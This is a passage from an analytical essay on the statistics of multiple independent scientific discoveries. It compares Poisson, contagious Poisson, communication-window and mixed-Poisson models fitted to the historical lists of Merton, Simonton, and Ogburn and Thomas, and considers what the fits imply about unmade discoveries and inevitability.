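If the lists do miss the low grades most, the close fit of Simonton's list, the best of the three, is at least partly luck, unless the bias takes one particular form. Suppose that Simonton found every multiple from triplets upward but only half of the doublets. Adding the missing doublets would cut his first ratio from 0.69 to 0.35 and leave the second at 0.69, whereas Price's model requires equal ratios. The exception is a bias in which every additional discoverer raises the chance of being listed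 by the same factor. The ratios then stay equal to each other but are all too high. With a factor of 1.5, the true μ behind Simonton's list would be 0.51, not 0.76.

The other way to reconcile the figures is to suppose that the Poisson distribution doesn't hold at grade 1, and that there are many more singletons than it implies. Merton's list gives some reason to think so. His ratios rise with the grade, and if that trend extends down to the missing grades, their ratios are below 0.85. Singletons would then be more numerous than the Poisson fit suggests, and nulltons more numerous still.

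The estimated numbers of singletons and nulltons depend on which distribution replaces the Poisson. The rule that each grade is 37% as common as the one below passes the chi-square test on Merton's list, with a score of 5.2. If it also holds for the missing grades, his 264 multiples imply about 450 singletons and 1,230 nulltons, compared with 224 singletons and 160 nulltons under the Poisson fit.

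## What happens to the counts when researchers learn of each other's results

In Merton's account, announcing a discovery forestalls other searchers, but Price's model leaves this out. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected to the chance reading on these grounds in two 1983 papers, *Historical Distributions of Multiple Discoveries and Theories of Scientific Change* and *Multiple Discoveries in Science*. If every discovery makes further independent discoveries of the same thing less likely, high grades should be rarer than the Poisson formula predicts. Brannigan and Wanner therefore argued that a *negative contagious Poisson* distribution explains the historical counts better. Their model is consistent with a version of the zeitgeist reading in which good communication, rather than the difficulty of the search, keeps the number of discoverers low.

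### A rate that changes after each discovery

Statisticians call a process contagious if one event changes the chance of the next. In *On a Contagious Distribution*, Rutherford studied the case where the chance of success on any trial depends linearly on the number of earlier successes. The contagious Poisson applies the same idea to events that can happen at any moment.

Take the whole period of search as one unit of time. Before anybody has made the discovery, discoverers appear at a rate a. After the first discovery the rate is a + c, after the second it is a + 2c, and so on. The number c is the contagion parameter. If c is zero, the rate never changes and the model is Price's. If c is negative, each discovery discourages the remaining searchers, as Brannigan and Wanner supposed. The usual formula for the chance that a discovery has grade k is:

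P(k) = [a(a + c)(a + 2c)…(a + (k − 1)c) / (k! c^k)] × e^(−a) × (1 − e^(−c))^k

For example, if a is 1 and c is −0.5, the first discovery halves the rate and the second reduces it to zero, so no discovery can have three discoverers. About 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 48% have one and 15% have two. Without contagion, 37% would have none, 37% one, 18% two and 8% three or more.

Contagion changes how many people make a given discovery, but it doesn't change the share of discoveries that nobody makes, because researchers can't react to a result before someone announces it. When k is zero, the formula reduces to e^(−a), which doesn't depend on c.

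The contagion parameter c also determines the spread of the grades. The variance divided by the mean is e^c, which is 1 for the simple Poisson distribution, less than 1 for negative contagion and more than 1 for positive contagion. In the example, this ratio is 0.61.

The percentages in this example of negative contagion are exactly those for two people who search in isolation, each with a 39% chance of success. In general, whenever a is a whole-number multiple of the size of c, the negative contagious Poisson is the same distribution as the binomial for a few searchers with fairly good odds. So even if Brannigan and Wanner's distribution had fitted the lists perfectly, it would not have shown that communication was the cause, because having few people at work on each problem would have produced the same counts.

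### Simonton's reply

Simonton replied in 1986, in *Multiples, Poisson Distributions, and Chance*. He first pointed out that as c approaches zero, (1 − e^(−c)) / c approaches 1 and each factor in the square brackets approaches a, which leaves e^(−a) a^k / k!, the simple Poisson formula. The simple Poisson is therefore a special case of the other distribution, and the dispute is about the size and sign of c.

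He then estimated c and reported that the mean and variance were so nearly equal that the contagious and simple versions gave virtually the same predictions. His own list, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's all gave a small positive value of c, whereas Brannigan and Wanner's account implies a negative one.

The ratio check used earlier on the three lists gives a similar result. In the contagious model, (k + 1) × n(k + 1) / n(k) changes by 1 − e^(−c) with each grade, so it should fall if contagion is negative and rise if it is positive. Merton's ratios rise, and the other two lists show no steady fall. Negative contagion also can't explain why Merton's list has more sextuplets than quintuplets. Li and colleagues found power-law distributions in modern collections of multiples and also concluded that multiples are not independent. Power laws have long tails, so this dependence is also in the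 opposite direction from the negative contagion Brannigan and Wanner proposed.

Positive contagion is hard to interpret as a fact about scientists, though. Literally, it means one discovery makes another *independent* discovery of the same thing more likely. This could happen if people learned that somebody had solved a problem without learning how, since a problem known to be soluble is more attractive. But a compiler might not count the second solver as independent. King, in *Variance Specification in Event Count Models*, treats contagion and heterogeneity as separate reasons for counts to depart from the Poisson distribution, and a rising ratio can come from either. Some discoveries may have been easier than others, and compilers' mistakes could also make the ratio rise. Simonton's estimate is therefore good evidence against one formula but weak evidence that announcements had no effect.

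Simonton also wrote that both distributions imply that multiples are less common than singletons and even than nulltons, and that more than a third of possible discoveries go unmade. For the simple Poisson, this is true only if μ is below about 1.1. The fit to his own list meets that condition, but the fits to the full lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas do not. Those fits imply more multiples than singletons and more singletons than nulltons.

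### Small contagion and large differences

Comparing the mean and variance of a list of multiples can't directly test whether the full distribution is Poisson. The grades in Simonton's list have a mean of 2.29 and a variance of 0.39, and the two would differ by about that much even if the full distribution were exactly Poisson. The test requires the mean and variance across all possible discoveries, which must be estimated from a model.

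The next table shows how much this matters. It fits three versions of the contagious Poisson to Simonton's list. Each version has a different value of c, and the parameter a is chosen to give the right average grade. These calculations are new and depend on the provisional counts by grade.

| Contagion parameter c | Variance divided by mean | Doublets | Triplets | Quadruplets | Grade 5 or more | Nullton share |
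|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.91 | 438 | 117 | 21 | 3 | 38% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 441 | 112 | 21 | 4 | 47% |
| +0.25 | 1.29 | 449 | 101 | 23 | 6 | 78% |
| Simonton's list | unknown | 449 | 104 | 18 | 8 | unknown |

Simonton was right that a little contagion hardly changes the predictions for grades 2 and above, but it greatly changes the predicted share of nulltons, the possible discoveries that no one makes. If the variance is 29% larger than the mean, that share is nearly four-fifths, compared with slightly less than half under the simple Poisson.

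The list cannot determine c precisely enough to narrow this range much. Simonton's first two ratios are both about 0.69, which suggests no contagion, but the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.2. The doublets, triplets and quadruplets are compatible with a c of 0.25, which would make the ratio rise by 0.22 per grade, and with a c of −0.10, which would make it fall by 0.10. Only the eight entries of grade 5 or more favor positive contagion, and much of that evidence comes from one octuplet.

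Truncation also makes Brannigan and Wanner's hypothesis harder to test. If an announcement stops other searchers, its main effect is to turn would-be doublets into singletons. A list of multiples excludes singletons, so it omits the count where the effect should be strongest.

### Six simulations

In another 1986 paper, *Multiple Discovery*, Simonton ran six Monte Carlo simulations. In this method, a computer uses random numbers to play out a process many times, and the researcher counts the results. It can handle rules that are too complicated for a formula. All six models began with the same chance mechanism. Simonton then added complications, including exhaustion of the possibilities, communication of successes, communication of failures, and differences in the probability of success.

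The six models gave the same distribution of grades for multiples. They disagreed about the frequency of nulltons.

A small change to Price's apple tree shows how this can happen. Suppose people pick in waves. During a wave, nobody can see what the others are doing, but afterwards everyone learns which apples are gone and tries only for the rest. The first wave has 0.76 pickers for each apple, so about 47% of the apples stay on the tree. The second wave is smaller, with 0.76 pickers for each remaining apple, and leaves 22% of the original apples. A third wave leaves 10%, and a fifth leaves 2%.

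Every wave has the same μ, so each produces singletons, doublets and triplets in the same proportions. A historian who tallies the grades afterwards will get a perfect Poisson fit with a μ of 0.76, however many waves there were. A μ of 0.76 implies that 47% of the apples are still on the tree only if the picking stopped after one wave.

Reporting failures can have the opposite effect from reporting successes, which frees researchers to work on other problems. A reported failure may deter them from a problem they could have solved. If the first wave reports that the remaining apples are out of reach and everybody believes it, nobody comes back and the 47% stay unpicked. Both kinds of report are common in science, and neither necessarily changes the ratio of doublets to triplets.

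This result weakens Simonton's own reply to Brannigan and Wanner, which took a nullton share of more than a third to mean that chance plays a much larger part than zeitgeist theories suggest. In the simulations, several chance processes have the same grades but different numbers of nulltons, so the grades don't determine that share. The simulations do support the more modest claim in *Stochastic Models of Multiple Discovery*, also from 1986, that random processes can generate the observed pattern of grades. That paper also makes the stronger claim that the underlying mechanism is stochastic rather than deterministic, which is harder to establish from grades alone.

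### Searching until somebody succeeds

Brannigan and Wanner's formula doesn't describe the effect of publication well. In the formula, each announcement lowers the rate by the same amount. A real announcement has no effect until the news reaches other researchers, and then nearly all of them stop working on the problem at once.

In a simpler model, many people work on a problem, each with a small chance of solving it in any given week, and they keep going until somebody succeeds. The news then reaches the others after a delay called the *communication window*. Anyone who solves the problem during this window counts as an independent discoverer, and everyone else gives up when the news arrives.

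Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the average number of further discoverers in the window. It equals the rate at which people are solving the problem multiplied by the length of the window. With many searchers who each have a small chance, the number of further discoverers is Poisson, so the grade is 1 plus a Poisson number:

P(k) = e^(−ν) ν^(k − 1) / (k − 1)!, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

There is no grade 0, since the search goes on until it succeeds. A discovery is a multiple if there is at least one further discoverer, which has probability 1 − e^(−ν). In a list that begins at grade 2, the average grade is 1 + ν / (1 − e^(−ν)), which equals Simonton's 2.29 when ν is about 0.53.

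The following comparison of the two models assumes that the counts for Simonton's 1979 list are right. The calculation is new and does not come from his papers.

| Grade | Listed by Simonton | Plain Poisson (μ = 0.76) | Communication window (ν = 0.53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not listed | 1,515 | 0 |
| 1 | not listed | 1,156 | 828 |
| 2 | 449 | 441 | 439 |
| 3 | 104 | 112 | 116 |
| 4 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
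| 5 or more | 8 | 4 | 3 |

The two models make almost the same predictions from grade 2 upward. The plain Poisson fits a little better, making the list about five times as probable as the window model does, but this advantage comes entirely from the eight entries of grade 5 or more, which neither model predicts well. If those entries are merged with the quadruplets, both models pass the chi-square test. If the plain Poisson were true, this test would need a list of roughly 15,000 multiples to have a good chance of rejecting the window model.

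The plain Poisson implies that 47% of possible discoveries go unmade, while the window model implies that none do. Announcements also strongly affect the counts in the window model. Over all discoveries, including singletons, the average grade is 1.53 and the variance is only 0.53, about a third of the mean. By the variance test, this is strong negative contagion of the kind that Brannigan and Wanner were looking for. Somebody who saw only grades 2 and above would find a nearly perfect Poisson distribution and could easily conclude that there was no contagion.

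The window model assumes that there are no nulltons; this is not inferred from the list. The model could equally assume that researchers abandon half of all problems before anyone solves them. Half of the possible discoveries would then be nulltons, and every other number in the column would stay the same.

A count of singletons would distinguish the two models, because the plain Poisson implies about 40% more of them than the other model, but singletons are hard to catalogue.

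The dates are more promising, since compilers often recorded them. In Price's model, nothing makes the discoveries cluster in time, so two people who make a discovery at random moments in the same century will be 33 years apart on average. In the window model, the gap can't be longer than the news takes to travel. Simonton's *Stochastic Models of Multiple Discovery* similarly uses a contagious Poisson to add a communication restriction that makes multiples roughly simultaneous. Bell and Gray filed within hours of each other, which fits the window model much better. Long-delayed rediscoveries, such as that of Mendel's laws, fit it only if the window can last for decades. But dates are imperfect evidence, because historians notice two discoveries in the same year more readily than a repetition forty years later, and a discovery may have been within reach for only a few years before someone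 made it.

### How long the window has to be

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan proposed a version of this model to explain why two people so often prove a theorem independently after it has been open for decades (Lipton 2011, *Busses Come In Threes, Why Do Proofs Come In Two's?*). *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) calls his proposal "tongue-in-cheek".

Regan assumed that a theorem is equally likely to fall in any year, however long it has been open. The rate of solution is then one divided by the average wait for a first proof. Lipton and Regan estimated how long the problems behind five famous pairs of proofs had been open, from 6 years for the theory of NP-completeness to 53 for van der Waerden's conjecture about matrices. They rounded the average to 25 years. If the mathematical community allows a year for news to spread, ν is 1/25, and about 4% of prominent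 theorems should have a second independent prover. Lipton thought the true share was higher in the fields he knew best.

Simonton's list makes the difficulty much worse. A ν of 0.53 means that 41% of discoveries are multiples. At a constant rate, the window must be about half as long as the average wait for the first discovery. For a problem that takes 25 years to solve, news of the solution would have to take 13 years to spread. Such a delay might be believable for the seventeenth century, or for results in obscure journals, but not for a famous theorem in the 1980s.

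Several readers of Lipton's post thought the mistake was assuming a constant rate. The mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that problems change from hopeless to reasonable when somebody develops the right tools. Richard Hamilton's work, for instance, made the Poincaré conjecture much easier, which raised the chance that more than one person would prove it, although only one did.

Another reader gave an even better example. In late September and early October 1984, a journal received four research announcements within a few days, each describing the same new polynomial for telling knots apart. The editors were satisfied that the four groups had worked independently. All four had been inspired by recent work of the mathematician Vaughan Jones, although in that reader's view someone could easily have found the polynomial in the 1960s. If the average wait really was 20 years and the rate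 was constant, ν for a one-week window would be about 0.001 and the chance of three further discoverers would be less than one in a billion, so Jones's work must have raised the rate enormously.

So ν depends on how fast people are solving the problem *when the first of them succeeds*, and depends little on the average speed over the preceding decades. A short window can produce many multiples if a new tool has just brought the problem within reach of many people. A low ν may mean that the problem is hard, that few people are working on it, or just that news travels fast. If news travels fast, a discovery can be certain to come soon and still have a single discoverer nearly every time, as Merton's argument about forestalled multiples requires.

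### News that doesn't always take the same time

With a fixed window, the model fits Merton's list and the Ogburn–Thomas list even worse than the plain Poisson does. Both models produce too few high grades because they treat every discovery alike. In reality, the length of the window varies between discoveries. News of the telescope spread across Europe quickly, while Mendel's paper went largely unnoticed for 35 years.

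The simplest way to allow for this is to suppose that, however long a result has gone unnoticed, the news is as likely to get out this week as any other. After each discovery there is a race between the next independent discoverer and the news. If the discoverer wins, the grade goes up by one and the race starts again. If the news wins, the search is over. With a constant chance q that the discoverer wins, each grade is q times as common as the one below it:

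P(k) = (1 − q) q^(k − 1), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on

This is the rule that fitted Merton's list when q was 37%. It was only a convenient curve at that point, but a mechanism now explains it. Matching the average grade gives a q of 42% for Ogburn and Thomas, 37% for Merton and 22% for Simonton. The table gives the chi-square scores, with entries of grade 5 or more merged as before. A score above a threshold between 6.0 and 7.8 counts against a model.

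| Model | Ogburn and Thomas | Merton | Simonton | Nullton share for Simonton's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Poisson | 10.4 | 19.3 | 6.2 | 47% |
| Fixed communication window | 14.1 | 26.1 | 10.0 | 0% |
| Varying communication window | 3.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 0% |
| Contagious Poisson with c equal to a | 3.0 | 5.2 | 1.4 | 78% |

The varying window passes on all three lists, unlike the plain Poisson and the fixed window. Like the plain Poisson, it has only one adjustable number, so its better fit doesn't come from extra flexibility.

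The last row has exactly the same scores. If c equals a in the contagious Poisson, each grade is the same constant fraction of the one below as in the varying window. Both models also give about 2,000 singletons for Simonton's list. They differ only in nulltons, of which the varying window has none and the contagious Poisson has about 9,000, so even a complete catalogue of every discovery ever made, singletons included, would not help choose between them.

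## Discoveries that are not equally easy to make

In Price's model, every possible discovery has the same μ, as if all the apples hung at the same height. Real discoveries vary greatly in how easy they are to make. Anyone who pointed a good early telescope at Jupiter was likely to notice its moons, but few people in any century could have proved a hard theorem. When μ differs between discoveries, the grades follow a *mixed Poisson distribution*, which is an average of Poisson distributions with different values of μ, each weighted by the share of discoveries with that value.

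Suppose 500 of 1,000 apples hang low, with μ = 1.8, and the other 500 hang high, with μ = 0.2. The average is still one picker per apple.

| Grade | All apples alike (μ = 1) | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 492 |
| 1 | 368 | 231 |
| 2 | 184 | 142 |
| 3 | 61 | 81 |
| 4 | 15 | 36 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 18 |

The mixture has more apples with no pickers and more with many, because the pickers crowd onto the low branches and leave most of the high apples alone. A historian who saw only the multiples and used Price's model would badly underestimate how many apples are still on the tree. Three times the ratio of triplets to doublets gives an estimated mean of 1.7 pickers per apple, which implies that 18% of the apples are unpicked, when in fact 49% are.

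The ratio check from earlier can detect a mixture, because (k + 1) × n(k + 1) / n(k) equals the average μ of the discoveries that ended up with grade k. Apples with no picker are mostly hard to pick and apples with four are nearly all easy, so the ratio rises from 0.47 to 1.23, 1.71 and 1.79. *A modification of Chao's lower bound estimator in the case of one-inflation* (Böhning, Kaskasamkul and van der Heijden, 2018) states that the ratio can never fall in a mixed Poisson distribution, whatever the mixture. If some discoveries are easier to make than others, that could therefore explain why Merton's ratios rise and why his list has too many high grades for a single Poisson.

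### Accidents in munitions factories

Statisticians had already met this problem in counts of industrial accidents. In *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*, Greenwood and Yule (1920) asked whether workers who had several accidents were unlucky or were more likely than others to have them. One of their samples covers five weeks of accidents among nearly 650 women who made six-inch high-explosive shells.

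| Accidents | Women | Simple Poisson | Unequal liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 | 442 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 | 140 |
| 2 | 42 | 45 | 45 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 2 | 0.1 | 2 |

The simple Poisson predicts too few women with no accidents and too few with three or more. Greenwood and Yule considered two explanations and thought both were probably true. An accident might change a worker's chance of having another, for instance by making her nervous, or the women's chances might have differed from the start.

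They worked out the mathematics of both. They found a general solution for chances that change after each accident, but called it not altogether satisfactory because it was so laborious and its estimates so uncertain. Unequal liabilities were much easier to handle. They assumed that liabilities follow what is now called a gamma distribution, a family of skewed curves that start at zero. They admitted they chose this curve for convenience, and that no evidence favored it over countless others.

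For discoveries, let m be the average μ, and let r be a number that is large when the discoveries are nearly equal and small when they are very unequal. The gamma curve gives each μ a weight proportional to μ^(r − 1) e^(−rμ/m). Multiplying this by the Poisson chance of grade k, e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, produces another gamma curve, whose area has a known formula. Adding up over all values of μ gives:

P(k) = [r(r + 1)…(r + k − 1) / k!] × [r / (r + m)]^r × [m / (r + m)]^k

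This is the *negative binomial distribution*. Its variance is m + m²/r, so it is more spread out than a Poisson distribution with the same mean, and it approaches the Poisson as r grows.

The negative binomial distribution is identical to the contagious Poisson distribution with positive contagion when r = a/c and m = (a/c)(e^c − 1). Simonton's small positive c could therefore come from differences in difficulty between discoveries as easily as from contagion.

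Eggenberger and Pólya also derived the negative binomial distribution in 1923, from a model of contagion. *Distributions to model overdispersed count data* (Coly, Yao and colleagues, 2016) describes their model as an urn of colored balls in which drawing a color makes that color more likely on the next draw. The mathematician William Feller pointed out in 1943 that finding a negative binomial doesn't reveal which process produced it. He applied this warning to mixed Poisson distributions in general, according to *Power-law distributions, the h-index, and Google Scholar (GS) citations* (2014).

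Greenwood and Yule knew how many women had no accidents, but historians don't know the number of nulltons, so they have even less to work with. Dates could help a little, because discoveries of the same thing should bunch toward the end of the period in the contagious model, whereas unequal but steady chances would spread them evenly. But the growth of science would also make them bunch toward the end.

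Data from many separate years don't always settle the matter either. *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts* (2026) compares models of annual loan defaults, where one default may trigger others or a bad year may raise every borrower's risk. When the models allowed background risk to vary from year to year, including cumulative contagion still improved the fit for defaults as a whole, but including contagion that starts only beyond a threshold did not.

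### Papers that displace the same reference

To find multiples in citation data, Li and colleagues used the *disruption index*, D, which divides later papers into three groups. Some cite the paper in question but none of its references (n_i), some cite both (n_j), and some cite only the references (n_k). The index is:

D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

D runs from −1, when everybody who cites the paper also cites its sources, to 1, when nobody does. Li and colleagues interpret a positive D as a sign that the paper has displaced its most cited reference. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA has a D of 0.88, and it displaced a paper by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey that had proposed a rival structure earlier that year.

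Li and colleagues treat papers that displace the same reference as functionally equivalent and count them as a multiple, whose grade is the number of papers in the group. They selected 12,564 papers from their 40 million articles for this analysis. They examined the grades in four datasets, including Merton's list and the collection of 1,434 cases that they attribute to Simonton, and found long tails where a Poisson distribution would drop quickly. They concluded that the Poisson model is wrong but that Merton was right about inevitability. In their abstract, they attribute the Poisson model to Merton, although it was Price's.

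Their conclusion depends on whether papers that displace the same reference made the same discovery. Li and colleagues have decent evidence that D identifies breakthroughs. When they asked 20 scientists to name disruptive papers, the nominated papers had an average D of 0.21, which is in the top 2%. But two different breakthroughs can replace the same older work. In one of their examples, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, displaced a 1997 paper on an earlier kind of neural network. Their method would put a paper with a completely different replacement for that network in the same group.

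Li and colleagues also checked whether a displacing paper shares a topic with its top reference. It does 62% of the time, about 40 times as often as it would if both papers' fields were random. Chance is a very weak baseline here, because scientists mostly cite work in their own field. The check also compares each displacing paper with the reference it displaced, but a multiple requires the two displacing papers to match each other.

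Papers that share a reference may also be far apart in time. Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos displaced Lord Rayleigh's 1916 paper. Another paper could have displaced Rayleigh's in 1930 or 1990, and in 1990 its author would almost certainly have known about Lorenz's.

The index can also miss real multiples. In November 1974, two teams announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, in the same issue of a journal, and each paper cited the other. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, calculated that these mutual citations cut one paper's D from 0.80 to −0.64 and the other's from 0.085 to −0.11. Most later authors cited both papers, so each scored as an extension of the other. The D of Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on the origin of mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cited a paper by François Englert and Robert Brout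 with the same idea. A filter that keeps only papers with a positive D would discard all three.

A similar confusion appears in the instructions Li and colleagues wrote for a language model that sorted breakthroughs into types. They gave Alan Turing's paper on computability as an example of an advance on a paper it cited, by Alonzo Church. But Church and Turing had solved the same problem independently, so their discovery is a doublet.

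Kim and colleagues used another method, locating each paper by the later research that builds on it. They matched papers published in the same year that lay closest together, and checked by hand the 80 with more than 300 citations, all in physics. Fewer than half of these, 34, belonged to independent discoveries. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers, and 16 were neither. The proportion of independent discoveries may well be lower elsewhere. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found a lower rate of simultaneous discovery among papers from a leading AI conference and suggested that many of them look alike because they aim at the same benchmark.

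### What a long tail can show

The long tail in the citation data may come from the way Li and colleagues formed the groups. A few papers receive very many citations, while most receive very few. Suppose that one in a hundred papers that build mainly on an older work displaces it. A work with 200 such followers would then have two displacers, and a work with 2,000 would have 20. The grades would have a long tail because citation counts have one, even if no two papers in any group had made the same discovery.

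This objection doesn't apply to Merton's list, which he compiled from history. The list's tail is also longer than a Poisson distribution allows, but many different curves fit it. The next table shows how well four of them fit the provisional counts, using the same chi-square test and threshold (6.0 to 7.8) as before. The negative binomial with r = 1 is the earlier rule, in which each grade is 37% as common as the grade below it. In a power law, the number of discoveries of grade k is proportional to k^(−α), and an α of about 3.5 fits these counts best.

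| Curve fitted to Merton's list | Chi-square score | Singletons | Nulltons | Nullton share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 19.3 | 224 | 160 | 25% |
| Negative binomial, r = 1 | 5.2 | 453 | 1,228 | 63% |
| Negative binomial, r = 0.1 | 2.5 | 645 | about 13,400 | 94% |
| Power law | 1.5 | about 2,200 | undefined | undefined |

The power law has the best score, but the list is too short to establish it. The curves differ most in the far tail, where the power law predicts about three discoveries with ten or more discoverers, while the negative binomials predict almost none and Merton lists none. The power law also can't be extended to nulltons, because zero raised to a negative power is infinite. A good fit therefore can't be used to estimate how many possible discoveries go unmade, although inevitability depends on that number.

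The negative binomials do give an estimate, and it goes against Li and colleagues. They fit the long tail better than the Poisson does, and they imply more failures. If the tail is long because discoveries are not equally easy, then some are easy enough that many people make them, and many others are so hard that probably nobody will.

The essay *Measure for Measure* says it seems intuitive that a result reached independently by several researchers must in some sense be inevitable. In a mixed model this is roughly true of that particular result but not of discoveries in general, so famous multiples are a poor guide to whether a typical discovery would have happened anyway. If history were run again with every μ unchanged, the curve with r = 1 implies that a discovery of grade 9 would be made again 96% of the time, compared with 61% for a doublet and 47% for a singleton.

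### A lower bound for any mixture

The table's estimates of nulltons run from 160 to 13,400, so it would be useful to know what holds for every mixture. The ratios provide an answer. They can't fall as the grade rises, which means that:

n1 / n0 ≤ 2 × n2 / n1 ≤ 3 × n3 / n2

Here n0 is the number of nulltons, n1 the number of singletons, and so on. Rearranging the right-hand inequality gives a minimum for the singletons, and the left-hand one then gives a minimum for the nulltons:

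n1 ≥ (2/3) × n2² / n3

n0 ≥ n1² / (2 × n2)

The second bound is well known in ecology, where biologists use it to estimate how many species they have failed to see. *Convergence of Chao Unseen Species Estimator* contains a short proof based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (Σxy)² ≤ (Σx²)(Σy²). For each possible discovery, let x² be its chance of having no discoverer, e^(−μ), and y² its chance of having two, e^(−μ) μ²/2. Then xy is e^(−μ) μ/√2, which is its chance of having one discoverer divided by √2. Summing over all discoveries gives n0 × n2 ≥ n1²/2, where each n is the expected count.

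Merton's list has 179 doublets and 51 triplets. The number of singletons is then at least (2/3) × 179² / 51, or about 419, and the number of nulltons is at least 419² / (2 × 179), or about 490.

| List | Singletons: Poisson fit | Singletons: bound | Nulltons: Poisson fit | Nulltons: bound | Nullton share: Poisson fit | Nullton share: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ogburn and Thomas | 95 | 150 | 58 | 125 | 19% | 30% |
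| Merton | 224 | 419 | 160 | 490 | 25% | 42% |
| Simonton | 1,156 | 1,292 | 1,515 | 1,860 | 47% | 50% |

For all three lists, allowing some discoveries to be easier than others raises the estimated share that nobody makes. The increase is small for Simonton's list, which is already close to a single Poisson distribution. If all discoveries had the same μ, the bound would equal the true number.

In a real mixture, the true number can be far above the bound. For the tree with easy and hard apples, the formulas give at least 166 singletons and 97 nulltons, but there are actually 231 and 492. There is no matching upper bound, because adding a million possible discoveries with a μ of 0.001 each would create about 999,000 nulltons but add only half a doublet to the list on average. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the number of classes*, proved that confidence intervals in this kind of problem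 are necessarily one-sided.

The bound assumes that people search independently for a fixed period. It holds for every mixture of Poisson distributions, but other processes can violate it. For example, the model with a fixed communication window has no nulltons, but applying the formulas to its 439 doublets and 116 triplets for Simonton's list would give at least 1,400 nulltons.

A valid lower bound can still be calculated if the first announcement ends the search immediately for some discoveries and has no effect on the others. Böhning and colleagues designed their version of the bound for populations in which some members can't appear again after their first appearance. In Dutch police records of domestic violence from 2009, for example, some offenders may have stopped after one contact with the police. The usual formula, which uses the number of people recorded once, estimates about 118,000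 unrecorded offenders. The new version uses only the numbers recorded two and three times and estimates about 49,000. Forestalled discoveries likewise contribute only singletons and nulltons, so the doublets and triplets still give a valid minimum.

The bound also assumes that many people work on each problem, each with a small chance of solving it. If only ten people work on each problem, the same algebra with binomial distributions lowers Merton's minimum from 490 nulltons to about 350.

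Errors in the record can have larger effects. If Merton found every triplet but only half of the doublets, the corrected minimum is eight times as high, at about 3,900. If ten of his doublets were really triplets whose third discoverer he overlooked, it drops to about 290. Even if every entry in Merton's list is correct, sampling error gives the minimum an approximate 95% range of 240 to 990, because the formula cubes the number of doublets and squares the number of triplets.

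## Whether the fit counts against inevitability

Price supplied the model, and Simonton used it in 1978 to argue against inevitability. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a discovery is inevitable, there is almost no chance that everybody misses it.
2. The share of possible discoveries that everybody misses is e^(−μ).
3. The historical lists put μ near 1.
4. So people miss a third or more of all possible discoveries, and discoveries in general are not inevitable.

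The arithmetic is right, since e^(−1) is 37%, but "a third or more" holds for only one of the three lists. The Poisson fits to the full lists gave 19% for Ogburn and Thomas, 25% for Merton and 47% for Simonton. Even 19% would be far too high to be consistent with Kroeber's view.

Forty years later, Simonton (2018) stated the conclusion much more bluntly. He wrote in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* that the close match with the Poisson distribution throws any deterministic explanation "immediately into the trashcan". He explained that the distribution describes events so improbable that they rarely coincide, such as Prussian officers dying from horse kicks.

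This version of the argument fails because it leaves out μ, the average number of discoverers per possible discovery. The Poisson distribution requires each individual's chance to be small, but it puts no limit on the chance that somebody succeeds. Suppose an army has 100,000 men, and each has one chance in 20,000 of dying from a horse kick this year. The army should expect five deaths, and the chance of a year with none is under 1%, so some deaths are virtually inevitable. Similarly, if μ were five, the multiplicity counts could fit a Poisson distribution perfectly even though almost every possible discovery was made. The fit alone is therefore no evidence against inevitability, and the argument also needs μ to be low. A bad fit doesn't establish inevitability either, although Li and colleagues rejected the Poisson model and kept Merton's conclusion.

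### Late or never

Only some people who call discoveries inevitable mean that they arrive on schedule. Kroeber meant this when he wrote of 1900 that Mendel's laws "infallibly must have been discovered then". Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) makes the conditional claim that an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place. The writer Kevin Kelly is closer to Kroeber. He argues in *Progression of the Inevitable* that the next technological step comes "as if on cue" once the supporting technology exists: "If inventor X does not produce it, inventor Y will."

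A μ near 1 is a serious problem for Kroeber and Kelly, but not for someone who thinks only that the discovery will come eventually. If μ is 1 for each thirty-year generation and people keep searching at the same rate, only 5% of the possible discoveries are still unmade after three generations, and less than 1% after five.

This defense works only if people keep searching, and they may not. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* gives two examples. In 1619, Johannes Kepler classified the ways to tile a plane with regular polygons so that every corner looks the same. The next known discoverer published in 1887, and two more followed in 1905 and 1907. Camille Jordan's 1870 book on permutations contained most of a theorem that Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved in 1979. The mathematician Peter Cameron suggests that the theorem had not seemed worth pursuing, because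 it was of little use until mathematicians could combine it with a much larger classification.

The knowledge needed for Jordan's theorem was available for over a century before the theorem was discovered, which counts against the view that knowledge alone makes a discovery inevitable. The case fits the zeitgeist reading better if the "times" include a need for the result. But if defenders can always say that the need hadn't arisen yet, the reading predicts little.

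### The speed of news

The formula e^(−μ) also holds only if people stop searching for every discovery at the same moment, whether or not anyone has made it. The model with a communication window drops this condition, and every discovery in it gets made, yet it fits Simonton's list nearly as well as Price's model does.

Simonton's own evidence strengthens this objection. Defenders of the zeitgeist reading point out that many multiples are simultaneous, and he replies that simultaneity may only reflect how quickly news travels. The average interval between duplicates fell from about 86 years in the 16th century to about 2 years in the 20th. Grades fell as well, which he attributes to faster communication. The general point is still plausible, although part of the drop in the interval must be an artefact, because a list compiled in the 1970s can't include a 1950 discovery that somebody repeats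 in 2030.

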